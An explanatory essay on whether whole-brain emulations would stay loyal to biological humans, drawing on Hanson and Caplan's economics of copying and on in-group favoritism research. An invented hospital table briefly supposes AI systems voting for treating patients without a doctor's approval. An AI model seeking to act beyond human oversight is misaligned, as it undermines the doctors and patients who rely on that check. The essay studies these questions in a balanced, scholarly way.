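# Would Emulated Human Minds Stay Loyal to Biological Humans?

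## What is an emulated mind, and why might its loyalty to humanity be in doubt?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying how a particular human brain works into software. A laboratory would scan the brain in enough detail to capture its cells and their connections, build a mathematical model of each part, and run the models together on a computer. If the models were good enough, the program would behave as that person would, with the same memories, habits and attachments. Such a program is called an emulation, though some writers say "upload" or "em". A biological human is a person who lives in an ordinary brain and body. No emulation of a human, mouse or fly exists.

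Emulations would share a past with biological humans but live in very different circumstances. They might still regard the rest of humanity as their own kind, or they might come to see one another as "us" and biological humans as "them".

### From a brain to a program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure and building the model. Recording has to come first, because mapping destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram of the brain. In the model, each neuron becomes an equation that turns incoming signals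 into outgoing ones. The recordings help set the numbers in those equations, such as the strength of each synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another).

Emulating a brain doesn't require a theory of the mind. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared the process to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as they understand the programming language. Similarly, an engineer would need a good account of the brain's small parts, but not of how they add up to a person. This may be the most important fact about the technology for the question of loyalty, because the emulation's values are copied along with everything else, and nobody chooses them at any step.

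An emulation also differs from an imitation. A language model trained on someone's diary might reproduce the author's style and opinions, but Zanichelli and colleagues class it as a simulation because it matches the author's outputs without their inner causes. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make up an answer, while an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, the model could repeat the author's professions of love for humanity without having whatever produced them in the author.

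### Four differences from a biological person

The most radical possibility is copying. A computer could read out an emulation's state and start a second emulation from it. The two minds would start out identical and then diverge. All the emulations descended from one scanned person form a copy lineage. Copies need no childhood or schooling, so their numbers could grow as fast as factories could make computers. Hanson guessed that some families of copies would be very loyal to each other and others would fight constantly.

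An emulation can be backed up, so if an accident destroys the running copy, its owner or friends can restart the last saved version, which lacks only the experiences since the save. Some people would still call that dying, but Hanson expected others to treat it more like forgetting an evening after drinking too much, and to take more risks as a result.

An emulation's speed is adjustable, because a faster computer runs the same mind faster. The time an emulation experiences, called subjective time, equals calendar time multiplied by its speed relative to a biological brain.

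An emulation runs on computer hardware that needs electricity and cooling. Whoever controls the hardware could pause, delete or copy the emulation against its will. Biological humans depend on food and air, but nobody else can pause them. Hanson worried particularly about theft. If pirates stole one copy of a person, millions of enslaved copies might end up in hidden places, so he thought emulations would be somewhat paranoid about security.

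### The doubt, step by step

Part of the appeal of emulation is that it seems to offer a powerful digital mind with human values already inside. Zanichelli and colleagues mention this hope among the motives for the research. Max Schons, who led their project, started out with it and is now less certain, given how fast AI has developed, as he explains in Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Quite apart from timing, the hope has a difficulty of its own:

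1. People would trust emulations because emulations have human values.
2. Human values, as people actually hold them, include staying alive, seeking status and favoring one's own group.
3. A faithful emulation keeps these along with kindness and conscience, because the copying works below the level at which anyone could pick and choose.
4. Among biological humans, these same motives contribute to feuds, ethnic conflict and war.
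5. So a faithful copy carries the motives behind human group conflict, and a more accurate scan does nothing to remove them.

Emulations might have a motive for disloyalty and never act on it, and they would favor one another as a group only if they saw themselves as one. Psychologists call a group that a person identifies with an in-group, and other groups out-groups. In-group favoritism means treating one's own group better, which need not involve wishing anyone else harm. An emulated grandmother from Lyon would already have several in-groups, such as her family, her parish and perhaps a football club, none of which depends on what a brain is made of. But in experiments, people favor strangers who share a trivial label with them, which suggests that new loyalties can form quickly. Hanson thought the outcome would depend on how much emulations lived apart from everyone else, and in 1994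 he argued for integrating them fully into ordinary society.

There are also two reasons to doubt step 3. First, the emulations that exist in large numbers may not resemble people in general. Hanson expected investors to seek out a few capable volunteers with extreme and pliable values who would work for very little, and copies of them to fill most jobs. Second, a copy may not be faithful to the original. Sleep loss, antidepressants and small genetic differences all alter how people feel, learn or remember, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning could begin as the original person and gradually become someone else. That would be a different problem from disloyalty, although the difference might not matter to the biological humans affected.

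### Two cases: fast and cheap, slow and costly

Nearly every argument about emulations and biological humans changes with the number of emulations and their speed. Two assumptions mark out the range.

In the fast-and-cheap case, emulations are numerous and inexpensive, and they run hundreds or thousands of times faster than biological humans. In the standard version, described in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), emulations typically run at 1,000 times human speed, earn wages that barely cover the cost of existing, and are mostly copied from the best few hundred humans. The whole era might last only a year or two of calendar time. These figures apply to a scenario in which emulation is the first kind of cheap human-level AI and computers can run a brain for very little money. In 1994 Hanson assumed that 10<sup>15</sup> instructions per second and 10<sup>15</sup> bits of fast memory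 would be enough to run a brain.

In the slow-and-costly case, emulations are few, expensive and run at about human speed. The figures here come from a 2026 estimate that builds on the work of Zanichelli and colleagues. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. Updating a fairly detailed model of all of them 10,000 times a second takes about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, some 14,000 times Hanson's 1994 figure. Better programming can avoid much of this computation by skipping the synapses that are idle, as most are at any moment. Memory then becomes the limit. Storing the state of the synapses takes roughly 1 to 3.5 petabytes, and an H100, a widely used Nvidia data-center chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 such chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the middle estimate of 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour. Schons also estimates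 that a human brain would need about 20,000 chips.

The model's speed is also limited because it advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every chip must finish its share of the calculation and exchange signals before the next step can start. At five times real time, each step has 20 microseconds, and calculation alone takes about 11. At ten times real time, each step has 10 microseconds, which is too short for the calculation. At 1,000 times, each step would have a tenth of a microsecond, less than a signal needs for a round trip across the network.

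| Running speed | One calendar hour | One calendar day | One calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/120 of human speed (largest run so far) | 30 seconds | 12 minutes | 3 days |
| 5 times (upper end, slow-and-costly case) | 5 hours | 5 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 times (Hanson's typical emulation) | 42 days | 2.7 years | 1,000 years |

The first row refers to a 2024 experiment at Fudan University in China, which Schons describes. Researchers ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips for about five minutes of biological time. They had to guess most of the wiring from a coarse MRI scan, so it was a test of computing capacity, not an emulation of anyone.

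The slow-and-costly figures describe early emulations on mid-2020s hardware. They would fall if engineers could discard weak synapses without changing the person, or if a much simpler model of the neuron was enough. They would rise if the model had to follow individual molecules. Nobody knows yet which of these holds. The two cases might also be stages, with a few expensive emulations first and many cheap ones much later. Reaching Hanson's speed would still require a different kind of machine, because buying more of the same chips doesn't reduce the time signals take to travel between them.

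### Where the science stands

Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with its 300 or so neurons, since 1986. They have spent more than 25 years trying to simulate the animal, with little success, according to Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains*. Modelers have enough computing power, but they have to guess how the wiring behaves because the best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons while it lies still and under a third while it crawls.

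Work on the fruit fly has gone better. In 2024 a group at Berkeley ran a model of all of the roughly 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain and reproduced its responses in feeding and grooming, though with most of the virtual brain silenced. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented the largest brain map to date, covering the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. The map contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Hobbyists soon had it "playing" video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined these demonstrations and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The map gives the number of connections between two neurons but not the exact strength or delay of each.

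A more serious attempt came in November. In *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, 许 (2026) reported from a neuroscience conference in Washington that researchers had linked the fly's wiring to a virtual body with 96 leg muscles. When the virtual fly turned left or right, some of its neurons showed patterns like those in living flies. This is better evidence than a convincing walk, which is easy to produce. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) and colleagues at the University of Washington connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body and trained another network to translate between them. The result walked very realistically but had no biological meaning. Anyone who judged a human emulation by its conversation alone could likewise mistake realistic behavior for a faithful copy of a mind.

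Models of the mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, cover only some regions, and the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish three to eight years away and a human one a few decades away. Schons suggests the late 2040s for a human brain, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but calls this optimistic and allows for a delay of 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because they would combine data from many brains. A generic emulation would have no particular family or past to be loyal to, so the usual question about loyalty applies to emulations of specific people, which would come later and be harder to make. The "digital twin" of the human brain in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital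 twin of human* (2026) would not be an emulation of a specific person either, because its builders plan to train a model on five years of data, not to copy a scanned individual.

### A third party

In his 1994 scenario, Hanson supposed that designing intelligence from scratch might prove harder than copying a brain. But powerful AI now looks likely to exist well before any human emulation. Such AI would speed up emulation research, although much of the work is handling tissue, and chemistry limits how fast that can go. In the 2026 estimate, the first human emulation comes at least six months after human-level AI even if nearly everything goes right, and a gap of more than a year is more likely.

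Emulations and biological humans would therefore share the world with AI systems and the companies and governments that run them. These other parties would probably help to build, host and monitor the first emulations, and they could side with either group or restrain both. Faced with a threatening AI, emulations and biological humans might even remember how much they have in common, although that is speculation.

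AI also weakens the economic case for making emulations in large numbers. If an emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run and thinks at one to five times human speed, each hour's worth of human thought costs $8,000 to $40,000. A senior professional costs perhaps $200 an hour, and an AI system would probably do most of the same work for less. People would then make early emulations mainly because they wanted a specific person. AI might still make emulations fast and cheap by designing better hardware or compressing the models, but they would then be numerous only because of a technology that had already surpassed them.

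### What can count as evidence

No emulation exists to study, but experiments on ordinary people bear on the question fairly directly, because a faithful emulation would start out with an ordinary person's psychology. However, the subjects each had one body and lived at the same speed as everyone around them, and a typical experiment ends within hours. The results may therefore describe an emulation well in its first week but badly after five hundred subjective years.

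Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, applies equally to software and biological humans. It can show that two parties with certain aims and options would end up fighting even though neither wanted to. We would need evidence from outside game theory to know whether emulations and biological humans would have those aims and options.

Historical cases involve real groups with a great deal at stake, over longer periods than any experiment covers. Colonies have broken away from the countries that founded them, and strong peoples have ruled weak ones. But none of those groups could copy its members or restore its dead, and a writer can usually find a precedent for either answer. All three kinds of evidence apply best to the slow-and-costly case, in which a few emulations live at roughly human pace among biological colleagues. They are much weaker guides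 to emulations running at 1,000 times human speed.

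## What would an emulation want for itself?

Most people want to go on living, and a faithful emulation presumably would too, but it would need different things to survive. In a comment on the economist Bryan Caplan's (2016) critical review of his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson listed an emulation's necessities as computers, energy, cooling, structure and communication. An emulation would also need an intact backup and some control over copying.

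### Living on someone else's computer

| What it needs | What could go wrong | Who controls it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | A pause, or a slower speed than it wants | The owner of the chips |
| Electricity and cooling | An outage or an unpaid bill | The data center and the power company |
| An intact backup | Damage, deletion, or a backup that nobody restarts | Whoever stores the file |
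| Control over copying | Theft, or copies made against its will | Anyone who can read the file |

At the start, biological humans would hold all of this through their companies and governments. An emulation with a wage could rent what it needed. If its money ran out, it would face what Hanson called eviction from its brain and body. But unlike a hungry biological human, it could stay free by running more slowly, and so more cheaply, as Hanson describes in *The Future of Slavery*.

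Each extra backup makes a fatal accident less likely but gives thieves another copy to steal, and torturing a stolen copy would leave no physical evidence. In 1994, Hanson thought emulations might want bodies with "skulls" rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke in. In his later *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he put more trust in software, such as operating systems mathematically proven secure. Such software might stop an outside thief, but it would give an emulation much less protection from the owner of the machine it runs on.

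### Why copying pushes wages down

Hanson's 1994 argument about wages starts with an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are copies of herself. Someone offers to pay for one. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with none of these. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends largely on its income.

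Some invented numbers show what happens next. Contract law pays $100 an hour, the hardware costs $2 an hour (including repayments on the loan that bought it), and she would want at least $8 on top. In general, she accepts another copy as long as

*w* ≥ *c* + *m*

where *w* is the wage, *c* the cost of the hardware and *m* the least she would want beyond that. At $100 the copy is easily worth making, and the loan means that she needs no savings. But every copy is another contract lawyer looking for work, so *w* falls, and she stops agreeing to copies when it reaches $10. If a second lawyer would settle for $3 above the hardware cost, her copies bring the wage down to $5, and the first lawyer's copies no longer find the work worthwhile.

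Hanson concluded that even a few such people would push wages close to the lowest any of them would accept. There would be more contract lawyers, a large share of them copies of one person, and many of the original lawyers would have lost their work. A copy lineage could try to keep its wages up by limiting its numbers, as a software company limits its licenses. But emulations from other trades would retrain as lawyers if the wage covered the cost of learning the job.

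The argument has held up fairly well in newer economics, although the newer models are about AI. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a reproducible supply of AI workers lowers specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90 (in the model's units) and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, without reducing employment. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) finds that wages converge on the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work. That cost could be high. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than today's if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A biological worker would benefit because they can spend the money on food and rent, but an emulation has to spend it on computing power, so its cost of living would rise with its wage.

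*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) finds an exception for work whose quality is hard to measure, where pay rises because machines can't easily take over the work. Emulations would probably weaken that exception. A good emulation of a diplomat could do whatever the original did, measurable or not, and investors could also make copies of the emulation.

AI already weakens the case for costly emulations, and it could undercut cheap ones too. If an AI system can do contract law for $1 an hour, the wage falls below the $2 that the emulation's hardware costs, and the emulation can't close that gap by living frugally. In a later post, Hanson argued that no single team would invent general AI, that plenty of jobs would therefore remain for emulations, and that his scenario would still be pretty relevant if they earned only 10% of world income. That seems optimistic if powerful AI comes first,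 because even cheap emulations might then find work only where people wanted a human mind.

### When an emulation can't pay its way

The wage argument doesn't apply in the slow-and-costly case. At $40,000 an hour, running an emulation continuously would cost about $350 million a year, and no ordinary job pays anything close to that. The emulation would depend on the goodwill of sponsors, perhaps a laboratory, a government or a very rich family.

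The sponsors could save money by pausing the emulation instead of killing it, keeping the file and promising to restart it when costs fell. That promise might be reasonable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers a fourfold yearly fall in the cost of AI computation, and at that rate $40,000 an hour would become about $160 after four years and $10 after six. An emulation limited by memory might not get cheaper that fast. But a paused emulation can't remind anyone of the promise, and its sponsors might die, lose interest or run out of money.

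An early emulation would mainly want secure funding, a say over when it is paused, and a second backup held by someone independent of the sponsor. It might not want to be copied at all, since each copy would compete with it for the same budget.

### Which values would spread

Cheap copying lowers wages and also changes what the typical emulation is like. Human values can evolve by natural selection if people with certain values have more children and pass those values on, but Hanson thought this far too slow to matter now. The last few centuries cover only about a dozen generations, and children often disagree with their parents. A copied emulation has exactly the original's values and can start work the same day.

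In the contract-law example, at a wage of $7, the lawyer who wants $5 agrees to more copies and the lawyer who wants $10 does not. If the first lineage doubles every month while the second stays at one member, the first outnumbers the second by 1,024 to 1 after ten months. The average contract lawyer's view of what makes life worth living has then changed greatly, even though no individual's has. Hanson expected the first winners to be capable people who "value life even when life is hard". After that, values could change only as fast as individuals drift with age or adapt to extreme circumstances, though investors might speed this up by choosing whom to lend to. He also feared that someone would try drugs or torture on emulations, restarting from the same point each time, though he suspected that ordinary human variety would make this unnecessary.

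He thought that over many rounds of copying, selection would favor whatever gave a lineage the highest long-run financial return. It would work against people who were too reluctant to copy themselves and people who made copies just because they liked having them. Successful lineages would give up luxuries that did not make them more productive and tolerate gambles in which most copies fail and face eviction. They would rarely raise children, because copying an experienced adult is cheaper than bringing up a child.

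None of this selects for hostility or affection toward biological humans. An emulation that sent half its earnings to a biological granddaughter would have less to spend on copies than one that didn't.

The bioethicist James Hughes called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". In a 2006 debate with Hanson, he objected that selection would weed out emulations who might want unions or a minimum wage. Hanson answered that he was making a forecast, not a recommendation. He said that keeping wages far above the cost of making emulations would mean preventing the vast majority of them from existing, and that stopping selection would also require severe limits on copies of any one person. Both would take population controls far stricter than China's were at the time. In the slow-and-costly case, the expense already limits the number of emulations and copies, and the sponsors' choice of whom to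 scan matters much more than selection.

### Would their makers enslave them?

Hanson's lawyer decides for herself whether to accept a copy. Caplan, his colleague and frequent sparring partner, doubts that anyone would ask her. Caplan sets out the case in five steps:

1. Most people, and therefore most legal systems, wouldn't regard emulations as human.
2. Biological humans would at first control which brains get copied and what circumstances the copies wake up in, so slavery would be an available option.
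3. Leaving morality and law aside, the only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is poor information about what the worker can do, especially if the owner can select for docility.
4. Copying supplies the information. An owner could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and demand the same of all the others.
5. Human control would last, because emulations bred for docility would be unlikely to organize a rebellion.

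Caplan doesn't believe emulations would be conscious, so he considers this a fine outcome, with biological humans "fabulously rich and safe". If he is wrong about consciousness but right about the rest, biological humans are more likely to commit an injustice against emulations than to suffer one from them.

Hanson's main objection, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, is that threats of pain help only with the most routine and physical labor, and that the few hundred most productive people in the world today are motivated by other things. There is some historical support for this. Slave owners used full control, backed by pain, for rowing galleys, digging silver and picking cotton. Where a job needed judgment, they more often let slaves keep some discretion and income, and some slaves eventually bought their freedom. Docility isn't clearly an asset either. In personality research, it correlates with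 agreeableness, which helps in most jobs, but it correlates more strongly with neuroticism, which hurts job performance.

In his rejoinder, also titled *The Age of Em*, Caplan argues that research on motivation covers workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not, and they built a bomb quickly in fear of their lives. Caplan says slave owners offered rewards as well as threats because an owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have had to kill 90% of the workforce. With copies, the owner would know what each one could do and could set a demand that all of them could meet.

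The Soviet example shows that frightened people can do brilliant work, but not that fear improved it. The historical evidence is shaky even for simple labor. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) found some of Hanson's historical claims wrong. Historians also disagree about why cotton picking became faster before the American Civil War. *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”* (2015) cites former slaves' testimony that torture was the cause, while other historians credit better seed.

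Owners care about profit as well as productivity. Caplan, in *Robin's Turing Test*, points out that a worker's ability to quit greatly affects who gets the money. A slave who produces somewhat less than a free worker can still earn the owner more. How much more depends on the gap between the wage and the cost of the hardware. One reader commented under Hanson's review of slavery that once copying has closed most of that gap, owners have hardly anything left to take, and even a small preference among customers for free labor would make slavery unprofitable. But the gap is widest at the beginning, when the first cheap emulations would still earn roughly a human wage. Biological humans would also have the most control then, and the law would be least settled, so Caplan's warning is strongest for the early years.

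Hanson also argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that because scanning would at first be fatal, the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will. This protects them only as long as others keep their promises to them. Hanson concedes that if slavery were legal and one productive emulation were enslaved, its copies could fill a whole sector of the economy.

### Standing among peers

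People also want respect. In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give someone who seems useful to them. They argue that people care about status across cultures, ages and personalities. Some psychologists leave it off their lists of basic motives, partly because money and power do little for happiness, but the three argue that money and power are different from status. Disrespect may be the most common cause of anger. In one survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a raise for a better job title.

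Standing among the people one deals with seems to matter most. *The Local Ladder Effect* (Anderson, Kraus and colleagues, 2011) studied 80 members of student groups and found that respect within the group predicted well-being, while family income did not. It also followed 116 business students from just before graduation until nine months after, and found that their well-being rose or fell with the respect they had from their new peers.

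These results are correlations, and happy people may attract more respect. The original paper's one experiment failed to replicate. In *Status and subjective well-being*, Anderson and Hildreth (2024) used a different method, giving 226 students false reports of how their teammates had rated them. Students were happier when told that their own status was high, and also when told that everyone else's was low. In a second experiment with 405 students, the least happy were again those who believed they alone ranked low.

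All of this evidence comes from people with bodies, many of them American students, and the experiments measured their mood minutes after the news. Still, a new emulation would have the same motive, and much would depend on whom it compared itself with. In the slow-and-costly case, its peers would be the biological colleagues and friends who talked to it every day. It would have a good reason to value their company if they respected it, but it would be in roughly the position of the unhappiest students if they treated it as laboratory equipment.

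A cheap emulation would probably compare itself with other emulations working at its own speed, even if biological shareholders were far richer. The local-ladder paper quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that beggars envy more successful beggars, not millionaires. Hanson similarly argued that poverty would hurt less if nearly every emulation was poor. Copies might find one another more irritating than they find the shareholders, because it is hard to be admired for a skill that a million others have equally. Hanson expected members of large copy lineages to try harder to be different.

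### Where interests would clash anyway

An emulation might feel no more kinship with other emulations than people feel with others who share their blood type. It would still quarrel with some biological humans, but other biological humans would often be on its side.

Copying is the clearest example. Lenders and customers gain when a good contract lawyer is copied, while everyone who already practices contract law loses, whether emulated or biological. Hanson thought most biological humans could gain overall by owning shares in the firms that lend to emulations. A biological human with no savings would lose a wage and get nothing in return, and might want the same limits on copying as the emulated lawyer.

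Taxes come closer to dividing emulations from biological humans. Hanson suggested taxing emulations and their copies to compensate those who lose out, but he admitted that, measured per copy, this would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. Biological humans would have much larger incomes but also need much more to live on, so each side could sincerely believe it was the poorer one.

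An emulation that rents its hardware wants cheap, secure running time, while the owner wants a high rent and the freedom to use the chips for something more profitable. At first, all the owners are biological humans. Hanson expects their share of the world's income to fall slowly as emulations acquire property, while Caplan expects emulations never to own anything.

The hardest conflict to settle is over who may delete, copy or coerce an emulation. People can bargain over rent, but an emulation would be unlikely to accept the risk of being enslaved in exchange for a slightly better price. This conflict exists whether emulations are fast and cheap or slow and costly. It doesn't depend on any dislike of biological humans, since even an emulation that loved its biological family would not want a stranger to own it.

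## Would emulations see themselves as a separate group?

Conflicts over copying, taxes and hardware would often put some biological humans on the emulations' side. These conflicts would divide emulations from biological humans only if emulations came to think of themselves as "us" and of biological humans as "them". Psychologists have studied how people come to think this way since about 1970. It takes very little to start, but a person can switch between seeing the same neighbor as "us" and as "them" within a day.

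### A group made from almost nothing

Many older explanations traced prejudice to a real conflict, such as a fight over land or jobs. The social psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to know whether a conflict was necessary. In Bristol, he and his colleagues created groups with no history, no leaders, no meetings and nothing to fight over. Psychologists call these minimal groups.

In the first experiment, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from one school came in groups of eight and guessed the number of dots on a screen. In the second, according to Neeson's *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination*, 48 boys said which paintings by Klee and Kandinsky they liked. The experimenters then told each boy privately that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator", or that he belonged to the Klee or the Kandinsky group. They had actually assigned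 the boys at random, and no boy knew who else was in his group.

Each boy then divided real money between two others, whom he knew only by code number and group. He could never give any to himself. The psychologist Rupert Brown reprints one of the payoff matrices in his textbook *Prejudice*. A boy had to choose a single column:

| | | | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
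| Klee boy gets | 25 | 23 | 21 | 19 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Kandinsky boy gets | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

A Kandinsky boy who wanted the most points for his own group would choose the first column, which gives his fellow member 19 points and the Klee boy 25. On average, the Kandinsky boys chose a point between the 13/13 column and the one to its right, where their own member gets 12 and the other gets 11. They gave up six or seven of their own side's points to avoid falling behind, and the two recipients together got about 25 points instead of 44.

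That average is close to an equal split, so a wish to be fair probably explains part of it. In another matrix, the two amounts always added up to 23, so a fair split would have been about half each. The Klee boys gave 13 or 14 points to their own group's member and 9 or 10 to the other group's. Tajfel and Turner (1979) concluded in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* from several such experiments that people cared more about their group's lead over the other group than about how much their group received. People also gave smaller totals to two members of the other group than to two of their own, even though giving more would not have reduced what their own group received.

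Tajfel and Turner answered the objection that the boys had guessed what the experimenters wanted by saying that only a tiny minority of participants had any idea of the hypothesis, and that even they didn't always conform to it. Similar tastes can't fully explain the favoritism, because it persisted when experimenters openly assigned people to groups at random.

More recent work suggests that people may discriminate even without groups. In seven experiments with over 1,400 people in Britain, Eliane Deschrijver and Richard Ramsey had each participant choose a painting, estimate a number of dots or toss a coin, then give money to one other person, knowing only that person's choice, estimate or toss. Participants gave 43.1% more when it matched their own, according to the University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025). Ramsey says in his slides *Group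 bias and discrimination* that he isn't claiming groups are unimportant.

Two emulations share something much more striking than the result of a coin toss, so some mutual favoritism seems likely from the first day. But the people in these experiments knew almost nothing else about each other, and Brown suggests that they seized on the group label because it was the only information they had. An emulation that met another emulation would soon learn its language, profession and opinions, and would know far more about its own biological sister. So being emulated could easily create favoritism between strangers, but we can't tell from the experiments whether it would outweigh everything else an emulation knows about someone.

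### How strong is the preference?

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined the results of 212 experiments in which people could give something up to help someone. Overall favoritism, measured with Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual results), was 0.32, which is small to medium. This roughly means that if you picked one act toward an in-group member and one toward an out-group member at random, the in-group member would be treated better about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favoritism.

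The effect was larger when each person's result depended on what both did (*d* = 0.42) than when one person divided money and the other had no say (*d* = 0.19). This suggests that people favor their own group partly because they expect its members to cooperate in return. Ethical Psychology summarizes experiments in which removing this expectation could eliminate the bias in both children and adults. An emulation in the slow-and-costly case would depend mostly on biological colleagues and would have good reason to expect cooperation from them. A cheap emulation that did all its business with other emulations would learn to expect cooperation from emulations instead.

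Favoritism toward fellow citizens is just as widespread. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, gave 18,411 people 12 decisions each. In each decision, the participant and a partner both had 10 units of money and could send any number of them to the other, who would receive double. Some partners were compatriots, some were foreigners, and some had no stated nationality. People sent more to their compatriots in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The average difference was about 0.3 of a unit out of 10 (*d* = 0.22). Most of the money was hypothetical, but people behaved the same way in three countries where the researchers paid some of them real money.

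The preference hardly varied with a country's wealth, religion or quality of government, and it was no stronger when people expected their choices to appear online. Individuals within a country differed from one another about ten times as much as countries did. Scanning people who show little favoritism could therefore make a real difference, but nobody knows whether a test of this kind would predict their behavior after centuries of subjective time.

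Choosing kind people to emulate might not prevent emulations from favoring their own group. In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) assigned 1,850 people to groups according to how they had identified colors. The participants competed against the other group for a bonus, then chose repeatedly between a selfish and a generous division of money. The odds of a generous choice were 4.57 times as high when the recipient was in the participant's own group. Favoritism appeared in every country, though its size varied a lot, and generous people discriminated more than selfish ones. The contest may have made the effect larger than group assignment alone would have, but emulations and biological humans would also have many things to compete over.

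Members of real groups don't always favor their own. *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups* found no average preference for people from one's own center in a mentoring program. About 68% of participants treated both groups alike, 16% favored their own and 16% favored the other. *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism* (2025) found that favoritism varied considerably in two Colombian communities of Afrocolombian and Emberá residents, and that it seemed to follow beliefs about which group was poorer rather than identity itself.

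### When would an emulation count itself as human?

Tajfel and Turner explained the minimal group results with social identity theory. People want to think well of themselves, and part of their self-image comes from the groups they belong to, so they want their own group to compare well with others. The Bristol boys could compare their groups only by money, so they would give up some of it to get more than the other group. Emulations and biological humans would have many more ways to compare themselves. Emulations might take pride in their speed or long memories, and biological humans in having real bodies or being the originals.

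Social identity theory doesn't specify which of many possible groups a person will identify with at a given moment. Turner and his colleagues addressed this with self-categorization theory, set out in *Rediscovering the Social Group* (1987). A person can think of themselves as an individual, a dentist, a Catholic or a human being, depending on the situation. Hornsey (2008), in *Social identity theory*, finds it paradoxical that research so concerned with social context grew out of experiments that removed nearly all of it.

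Turner's rule is that people tend to use the category that best fits the differences they can see around them. He expressed the fit as the meta-contrast ratio:

*meta-contrast ratio* = *average difference between members and non-members* ÷ *average difference among members*

A high ratio means that a group's members resemble one another and differ from everyone else present. In an invented example, two emulations, two biological colleagues and two AI systems work for a hospital and rate two proposals from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favor).

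| Proposal | Emulations | Biological colleagues | AI systems | Ratio for "human" | Ratio for "emulation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI may treat patients without a doctor's approval | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 8, 9 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| The data center may pause emulations in a power shortage | 0, 1 | 7, 8 | 6, 7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |

On the first proposal, the four humans (emulated and biological) differ from the AI systems by 6.5 points on average and from each other by 1, so the ratio for "human" is 6.5 ÷ 1 = 6.5. The two emulations differ from the other four participants by 3.5 on average and from each other by 1, so the ratio for "emulation" is 3.5. "Human" fits better, so an emulation at this meeting would probably think of itself as one of the humans.

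On the second proposal, the four humans differ from the AI systems by 3.5 and from each other by 5, so the ratio for "human" falls to 0.7, while the ratio for "emulation" is 6.5. The emulation now sees its biological colleagues as part of the other side, even though its memories and values have not changed.

Fit affects which categories people use, but so does how easily a category comes to mind, as Brown notes. If every form and login page asked whether someone was emulated or biological, and every newspaper reported it, emulations would get into the habit of using the distinction even where it fitted badly. The ratio also gives every disagreement equal weight, although a threat to pause somebody clearly matters more than most.

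In the fast-and-cheap case, with a city of emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, nearly everyone an emulation met would be another emulation. Its residents would rarely think of themselves as emulations, just as people today rarely think of themselves as mammals. They would divide by trade, religion or copy lineage. They would think of biological humans mainly when a power bill, a new law or a shutdown order arrived, and so mainly as opponents. In the slow-and-costly case, an emulation would see biological humans every day in many different roles, and only some of those meetings would concern its hardware.

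### What would draw emulations together

A shared fate is probably the strongest influence. In a 1969 experiment that Brown describes, Jacob Rabbie and Murray Horwitz divided Dutch schoolchildren who didn't know each other into "greens" and "blues". Children who were told that a coin toss would decide which group got transistor radios then rated members of their own group more favorably. The color alone seemed to have no effect, though a later, larger test found a small one. A power failure, a security flaw or a change in the law on copying would similarly affect emulations as a group, with much more at stake.

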